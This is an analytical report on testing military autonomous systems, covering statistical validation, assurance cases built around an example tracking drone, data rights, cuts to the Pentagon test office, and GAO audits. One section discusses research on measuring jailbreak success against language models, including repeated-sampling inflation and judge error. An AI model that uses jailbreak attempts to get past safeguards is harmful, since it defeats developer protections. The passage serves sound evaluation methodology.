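If the search misses one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low. Suppose the patrol boat also fails when the sun sets behind the motorboat, but the testers' sample almost never includes a sunset. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that standard checks may not reveal such an error. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that these methods need many examples of failure to learn from. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) adds that estimates become less stable when the failures lie in several separate regions.

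As a partial remedy, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes ordinary scenarios into the sample. If they make up a tenth of the runs, no failure can have a weight above 10, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the result, although a rare type of failure may still not appear in the sample.

A more basic difficulty for the military is that testers have to supply p, which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls the "operational likelihood model". If the patrol boat meets rough seas on 5 per cent of missions instead of 1 per cent, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent. Testers can get the frequency of rough seas from weather records, but they have no records of how a future enemy will behave.

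If the enemy adapts, p depends on the boat's weaknesses. Smugglers who learn that the boat struggles in rough seas can wait for rough seas, and the boat will then fail on 20 per cent of missions, a hundred times the original estimate. Testers should therefore calculate a separate failure rate for each enemy tactic and report the highest.

*Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), suggests measuring how quickly adversaries find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can counter them. Suppose a red team needs ten days to find a tactic that works, and the developer needs 30 days to stop it. If this cycle keeps repeating, the system is vulnerable for 30 of every 40 days. Cutting the repair time to five days would reduce that to five of every 15. These figures assume that the enemy learns as fast as the red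 team, but unlike a single failure rate, they account for an opponent who adapts.

### When two red-team scores are comparable

A contractor might report that red teams defeated its drone in 20 per cent of attacks and a competitor's in 89 per cent, even if the two drones are equally good. One team may have counted individual sorties, while the other counted ten-sortie campaigns with at least one success. A red team that succeeds on 20 per cent of sorties has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

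Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in research on jailbreaks. One published comparison gave a success rate of 89 per cent for a new method and 31 per cent for an older one. For each forbidden request, the new method generated 392 responses with various settings and selected the most promising, while the older method generated only one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98 per cent of the time.

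They then sent one language model each request 50 times without any jailbreak, at a setting that made its answers highly variable. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent against the same model. The five-point gap means little because the studies used different judges, but much of the apparent effectiveness of some jailbreaks may come from the number of attempts.

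Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The scores must estimate quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing a score based on one attempt with a score based on 392, and the measurements must be valid. Measurements can be invalid if the test tasks don't represent what they are supposed to. For example, in one set of ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics, they judged that only one clearly broke the developer's policy.

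It can also fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the average measured rate is

measured rate = α × (share of real successes the judge recognises) + (1 − α) × (share of failures the judge mistakes for successes)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the responses from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This could happen if the judge recognised 76 per cent of the successes against the first system and wrongly counted 16 per cent of the failures as successes, while the corresponding figures for the second were 90 and 30 per cent. Testers therefore need to check the judge's errors separately for each system. On a range, they can use independent telemetry for much of the judging, provided it is equally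 accurate for both drones.

Another problem with military trials is that red teams learn. A team that attacks drone A in May will be better at attacking drone B in June. To allow for this, an army could give two teams the same time, money and access, and have them attack the drones in opposite orders. If both teams do better against drone B, it is probably the weaker drone.

### Claims, evidence and argument

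An assurance case combines results like these to support a decision. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims about what must be true of the system, evidence from tests and use, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. An army can have a precise claim and a lot of data but no good reason to think the data support the claim. Richard and colleagues consider the lack of such an argument the main problem with software agents in military headquarters.

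A review of 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracts 240 testing and evaluation practices. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices and argues that agents weaken all of them.

| What ordinary testing assumes | Why it may not hold for an agent |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample them | The agent can combine its tools in new ways |
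| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent selects its own sources |
| Connections to other systems are fixed | The agent can gain tools and partners after approval |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Early differences can grow over a long task |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Stored memory can change behaviour without an update |
| The objective is fixed | The agent can reorder its priorities |
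| Tests of components predict the whole | Agents exchange free text with no fixed specification |
| A person can supervise the system | Decisions may come too fast to check |

Richard and colleagues then propose ten narrower claims that an army might still be able to support. Three are about specifying the agent's job: it has a bounded mission, testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules. Three are about change: testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from random variation, find its cause, and make sure a correction reaches everything that depends on the mistake. The other four are about groups of agents: tests of single agents still hold for the group, and testers can observe the messages between agents, trace errors, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in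 the group.

The documented methods don't appear to support broad claims about autonomous defence systems. Narrow claims may be possible, but many of the methods needed to support them are still immature.

The review has limits, most of which it states. It covers only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Its account of how agents weaken each assumption is based on reasoning, without tests of any agents. Many of the proposed methods come from other fields, and nobody has tried them in military command. The review also doesn't assess methods for testing human supervision, although it identifies this as the largest gap. It is therefore more useful as a list of questions for an assurance case than as evidence about any particular agent.

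### A case for one claim about the drone

An army might make this claim about the example drone: "Software version 4.2 follows the correct lorry for ten minutes on at least 80 per cent of daytime sorties over open farmland, against a battalion with two weeks to prepare. The battalion can move, cover and paint its lorries, but it has no jammers and no copy of the software." The army sets the 80 per cent threshold before the first flight.

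A red team with the same means spends two weeks in free play. Its best tactic is to have two similar lorries cross under a row of trees, so that the drone sometimes follows the wrong one when they come out. The team then repeats this tactic in 60 new sorties, three a day for 20 days, at four farms that the developer has never visited. Because the team uses one tactic throughout, the failure rate measures how often the drone fails against that tactic. The sorties have to be new because the tactic may have looked best in free play partly through luck.

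Position loggers on the lorries and a range radar tracking the drone show that it lost the correct lorry on 4 of the 60 sorties. The drone itself reported only one failure. The testers calculate the reliability that each version of the evidence supports at 95 per cent confidence:

| Evidence | Reliability supported |
|---|---|
| Drone's own reports, sorties treated as independent | 92% |
| Independent telemetry, sorties treated as independent | 85% |
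| Independent telemetry, correlation of 0.5 within each day | 80% |

With that correlation, 60 sorties provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, so the testers also halve the number of failures, from four to two. The results then only just support the claim. If the correlation were 0.7, the same results would support about 79 per cent and the claim would fail.

The argument from these results to the claim has five steps:

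| Step | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone failed on 4 of 60 sorties | Loggers and radar | A logger or clock could be wrong |
| It fails less than 20% of the time against this tactic | The statistical bound | The correlation is an estimate |
| Other farmland will give similar results | Four unfamiliar farms | Four is a small sample |
| The fielded drone matches the tested one | Recorded software version | The next update ends the match |
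| **Weakest step:** the battalion won't find a better tactic | Two weeks of free play | One red team may have missed something |

Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires explicit treatment of "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong. The right-hand column is a short list of defeaters. More flights could reduce the doubt about the correlation, and more farms the doubt about other farmland. But another thousand sorties with the same two lorries under the same trees would not reduce the doubt about tactics that the red team didn't think of.

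The army could test the weakest step by giving a second red team the same two weeks without telling it what the first team did. If the second team finds a tactic that defeats the drone on half of its sorties, the claim is false, however good the other evidence is. If it finds nothing better, the army has more reason to believe the claim, but no formula can convert the two teams' results into a probability that the enemy will find nothing better. The claim also covers only an enemy with two weeks to prepare, so it should expire soon after the drone enters service.

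## Who controls the tests, the data and the decision to field?

The claim about the example drone depended on a range radar, four unfamiliar farms and a red team with two weeks to prepare, all of which cost money. A programme manager who controls that money can leave the radar running and still weaken the evidence, for instance by booking only dry days, sending the red team home once it starts to succeed, or discarding six bad sorties as instrument faults. People whose budgets and careers don't depend on the drone should decide which sorties to fly and which to count, because independent instruments only stop a developer from altering the record of a sortie.

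### Who decides what

In an American programme, control is usually divided like this:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How it can weaken the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the test | Programme manager | Overspending elsewhere comes out of the test budget |
| Owning the data | Whoever the contract names | The contractor keeps the raw telemetry and delivers a summary |
| Seeing source code and model weights | Contractor, unless the contract says otherwise | Testers can't trace the cause of a failure |
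| Choosing the red team | Programme manager at first, later the operational test agency | The opponent is weak or has too little time |
| Delaying fielding | Milestone decision authority | The official may already have promised a date |

For the largest programmes, American law bars a contractor that helped develop a system from setting the criteria for evaluating its operational test. Such a programme can't move to full-rate production until that test is over and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on it to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Director has no veto, so the Pentagon can still buy a system after a bad report. The office's influence comes from approving test plans and reporting the results to people outside the programme.

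A small infantry drone would probably be too cheap to come under these laws. Most of the safeguards that apply to it come from Pentagon policy, which the department can change or waive by itself.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Data rights are the government's permissions to use and share the technical data and software that a contractor supplies. Under the Pentagon's long-standing contract clauses, these rights depend mainly on who paid for the development. The government can do almost anything with data and software whose development it fully funded, but it can generally use those developed at the company's expense only internally. Commercial software comes with the company's ordinary licence. Many new drone companies develop their products with investors' money, so the government may have few rights over the detector it most needs to examine.

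The clauses give the government broader rights to test results, normally unlimited if the contract specifies the test as part of the work. But the contractor has to deliver only what the contract lists, so an army could have unlimited rights to 27 terabytes of flight video on a contractor's server and receive only a 40-page summary.

Even experienced staff find these clauses difficult. Officials from Maven, a Pentagon project that finds objects in images and video, held a two-day meeting about data rights with lawyers and contract staff and still wanted more training afterwards. This example is from k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, a summary of *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor. Air Force officials also had trouble getting timely data on the T-7A, a new training jet, and cybersecurity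 rules made large files hard to transfer, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

Companies have a good reason to be careful. A model's weights and training data may be a small company's only valuable property, and some of the analysts who work for the government are employees of other contractors. Useful contract terms would therefore limit who sees the data as well as requiring its delivery:

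| Obstacle | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Testers receive only summaries | Raw telemetry from every run, including failures, in a published format within a day |
| Testers can't attach their own recorder | A connector on the data bus and the right to use it |
| The company won't release code or weights | Inspection on the company's premises, with a sealed copy held by a third party |
| Outside analysts can't see the data | Access for named analysts who sign a confidentiality agreement and don't work for a competitor |
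| The model changes without notice | A version number and a list of changes before each update |
| A known weakness stays within one programme | Permission to warn every government buyer of the same component |

An army should ask for these terms while several companies are still competing for the contract. Once it has bought 2,000 drones from one of them, it will probably have to pay whatever that company charges for access.

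### Classified weaknesses

Classifying a test result hides a weakness from the enemy, but it can also hide the weakness from people who need to correct it. Suppose the army's red team finds that the example drone often confuses two similar lorries under trees, and the army classifies the result. The navy then buys a different drone with the same detector. If nobody on the navy's programme can see the army's result, the navy may discover the weakness only when its drone loses track of a real target.

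Testers could write two versions of each finding. The first, for every programme that uses the detector, would give the affected software version and warn of unreliable tracking near woodland. The second, for far fewer people, would describe the tactic. The risk is that an enemy who obtained the first version would learn where to look, but a weakness in a detector used by five programmes is also five times as useful to an enemy.

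Classified work also needs special rooms, computers and software. Without them, a programme can have a right to the data, a cleared analyst and a good method, and still be unable to use them together. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that tools for applying the Pentagon's AI principles were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

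### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Director's office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian posts and end its contractor support within a week. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memorandum that ordered the cuts, the Department of Defense justifies them by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

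The office's plans to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, may also have helped trigger the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) attributes this claim to unnamed sources.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each area. The total for May 2025 comes from Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

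| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The areas account for 89 of the original 126 posts. The rest presumably belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which dealt with emerging technologies. Other counts differ because some posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 106 filled civilian posts. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff in all and described a cut of more than half.

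The office also removed programmes from its oversight list, which fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly six in June 2025. With 45 posts, there would be just under four programmes per post.

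The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. One gap was in electronic warfare, which is important for drones that an enemy will try to jam. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, had been managing the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. Hegseth's order stopped that work, which disrupted the office's access to these independent records for about two months, although no one had altered them.

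GAO found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It didn't identify a case where this had happened, but a year is a short time to look. A missed fault may not appear until a war, and a smaller office would be less likely to find it.

By January 2026 the office had recovered 15 posts, and in June it was still analysing how many staff it needed. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026). Congress separately ordered a report on the effects of the cuts, but the office had not submitted it by May.

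The office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) reports that the Pentagon says the cuts save money, while critics warn of expensive mistakes. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has archived the old reports. Losing public reports could matter as much as losing staff for an office without a veto, because programme managers have less to fear from a finding that only their superiors will read.

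### GAO's October 2026 findings

Four months later, on 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees the work, but the armed services and agencies must do much of it themselves.

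Within that office, a Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. The department's working group on Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or meeting schedule. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

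GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these answers:

| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said none did |

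Project teams are supposed to look for risks, so the four that found none may be more worrying than the six that found some. A team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system after deployment probably hasn't reserved the staff, instruments or data rights for monitoring.

The survey is limited evidence about the department as a whole. It covered a small, unrepresentative sample of ten projects, some at an early stage, and officials were describing their own work. They answered between June and August 2025, before the current AI strategy. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not binding instructions (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A project can therefore ignore some of them without breaking a rule.

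GAO recommended a charter for the working group and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

A change in reporting lines may matter more for independence. Since August 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Officer has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. The office that oversees responsible use now answers to an official whose main job is to develop new technology.

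### Current AI policy and the new command

The January 2026 AI strategy lets a Barrier Removal Board waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by statute. It also directs the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the removal of old barriers but argue that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The June presidential memorandum on military AI made assurance one of its four pillars but didn't name a responsible office or provide any money.

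Most of the rules specific to autonomous systems are policy, so in principle the board could waive parts of them, but it couldn't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major programmes.

Thirty days is enough for some tests of a language model. Testers can run thousands of convoy-planning tasks in parallel over a weekend. Finding a new kind of attack takes longer, because people have to study the model, try an attack and think about the result. If the red team needs two weeks and the developer needs another three to fix the problems it finds, the deadline passes before anyone can test the fixes. In May 2026 the department increased the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, so the same testers may have to examine several new models at once.

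The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could give one organisation control over many of these decisions. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners are to discuss its proposed acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December 2026 and nominate a commander by 7 January. None of the milestones she reports concerns testing.

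If the command buys drones, tests them and sends them into battle, one commander could pay for the tests, choose the red team and decide whether to field the drones. But a central command could also give every drone programme the same test range, instruments and experienced red team, which few could afford alone. The legislation could require an outside organisation to run the final trials. Congress may not get to decide, however, because the planners say Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the command if no law is passed.

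### The case for speed

Ukraine's experience suggests that people can die waiting for a weapon, and that early use shows developers how real soldiers and enemies behave. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops had better weapons sooner. If an enemy changes tactics every few weeks, a two-year test programme may also be useless, because it will have measured performance against tactics the enemy no longer uses.

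There is good evidence that the Pentagon is slow. The head of GAO at the time called it "alarmingly slow" at delivering new weapons, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. Traditional contracts can take up to two years to award, and officials on an Army AI project told the auditors that five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't suit AI. But these examples concern contracting and planning, so they don't show how much of the delay comes from testing, and dismissing testers won't speed up contract awards.

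A more specific complaint is that tests are duplicated. Suppose the contractor, the programme's testers and the operational test agency each want the same 30 daylight flights. At three flights a day, the 90 flights take 30 days. If all three accept one set of flights, recorded by range instruments, they save 20 days, and each can still analyse the data separately. However, the operational test agency also needs some flights that the contractor didn't plan, because otherwise it can only check the contractor's analysis.

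Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq are probably the best precedent. In 2007 the Pentagon had factories build them while testing was under way, and thousands reached the troops by the end of 2008. Testers had an unusually clear first question, whether the vehicles protected people from a blast, and could leave much of the rest until later. They could not learn as much from any single test of a drone that chooses its own targets.

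### The case for independent testing

Correcting a fault or adding a data connector usually costs more once production has started. The Pentagon began buying F-35 fighters years before it finished testing them, and by 2013 it expected to spend about $1.7 billion on altering aircraft to fix faults found in tests. That was less than 0.5 per cent of the planned purchase cost, so supporters of faster fielding could reasonably argue that earlier delivery was worth the money.

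The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, is stronger evidence. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1985, after spending about $1.8 billion, because realistic tests showed it was not worth the cost. Realistic tests before production would have saved much of that money, which no later repair could recover.

Developers, however honest, also have too much at stake to judge their own systems, because their company may not survive a failed trial. Kane and Chaudhry add that a rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because soldiers will learn not to trust a model and will stop using it if nobody has found out how it fails.

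A rough calculation shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Testing before fielding prevents more harm than it causes if

chance of a serious fault × chance that the test finds it × harm the fault would cause > months of delay × harm prevented by each month of use

Suppose the drones would prevent two casualties a month and testing delays them by three months, which leads to six casualties. There is a 20 per cent chance of a fault that would cause 40 casualties before anyone corrected it, and the test has a 75 per cent chance of finding it. The test therefore prevents 0.2 × 0.75 × 40, or six casualties on average, the same number that the delay causes. A test of the same quality that took only one month would still prevent six casualties, but the delay would cause only two. If a weak red team had only a 25 per cent chance of finding the fault, the three-month test would prevent two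 casualties on average and the delay would still cause six.

An army can rarely estimate these numbers well, but the calculation still shows that a slow, weak test suits neither side. Both should favour spending more on testers, instruments and early preparation, which can shorten the delay and improve the result. The 2025 cuts instead left fewer people to notice a fault, though they might have shortened reviews.

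### Proposals for reform

Continuous testing starts during design and continues after fielding. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for this kind of testing, including involving testers earlier, getting regular feedback from users and testing with digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a particular system. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had addressed none of the 13 by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

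This approach finds faults early, but testers who have spent two years helping to improve a drone may find it hard to fail it, so different people should run the final trial. Repeated testing also makes hidden test data less useful. The developer learns a little about the hidden images from each reported score, and after 50 versions may have tuned the detector to them without seeing any. Testers therefore need new images throughout the programme.

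Shared ranges would let many programmes use the same radars, recorders and red teams. They could also have a central budget, so that no programme manager could save money by removing an instrument. GAO suggests that the Pentagon may similarly need its own store of test data instead of one that a contractor manages. The difficulty is waiting time. If programmes ask for one-week bookings at random times, a standard formula gives

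average wait in weeks = u / [ 2(1 − u) ]

where u is the share of weeks in which the range is busy. A range that is busy half the time has an average wait of half a week, but at 90 per cent the wait is four and a half weeks. A shared range needs idle weeks to be fast, and those will look like waste to anyone trying to cut its budget.

Staged approval lets some soldiers use a system while testing continues. For the example drone, the stages might be:

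| Stage | Drones | Permitted use | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Daytime reconnaissance, with a soldier confirming each vehicle | Safety tests and a working recorder on every drone |
| 2 | 200 | Following lorries over open farmland | An adaptive trial with independent telemetry |
| 3 | 2,000 | The full operating envelope | A second red team and a review of every failure in stage 2 |

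This addresses much of the case for speed, because some units get the drone within weeks and a fault affects 20 drones before it can affect 2,000. But supporters of early use tend not to mention that the enemy may capture one of those 20 drones and have months to study it before the other 1,980 arrive.

The larger danger is that nobody will want to return the drones to an earlier stage. By stage 2, the soldiers depend on them, the company has hired staff and a general has praised them in public. An army can reduce the pressure to continue by giving each approval an expiry date, as it would a claim in an assurance case, and returning the drones to the previous stage unless someone renews the approval.

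Expiry dates won't help if the programme manager can sign the renewal. Of the three proposals, staged approval makes the best use of early experience, but it depends most on an outside tester with the data, the staff and the authority to hold a system at its current stage. The Pentagon's operational test office has never had that authority over most small drones. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee the Pentagon's fast-track programmes. The office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026.
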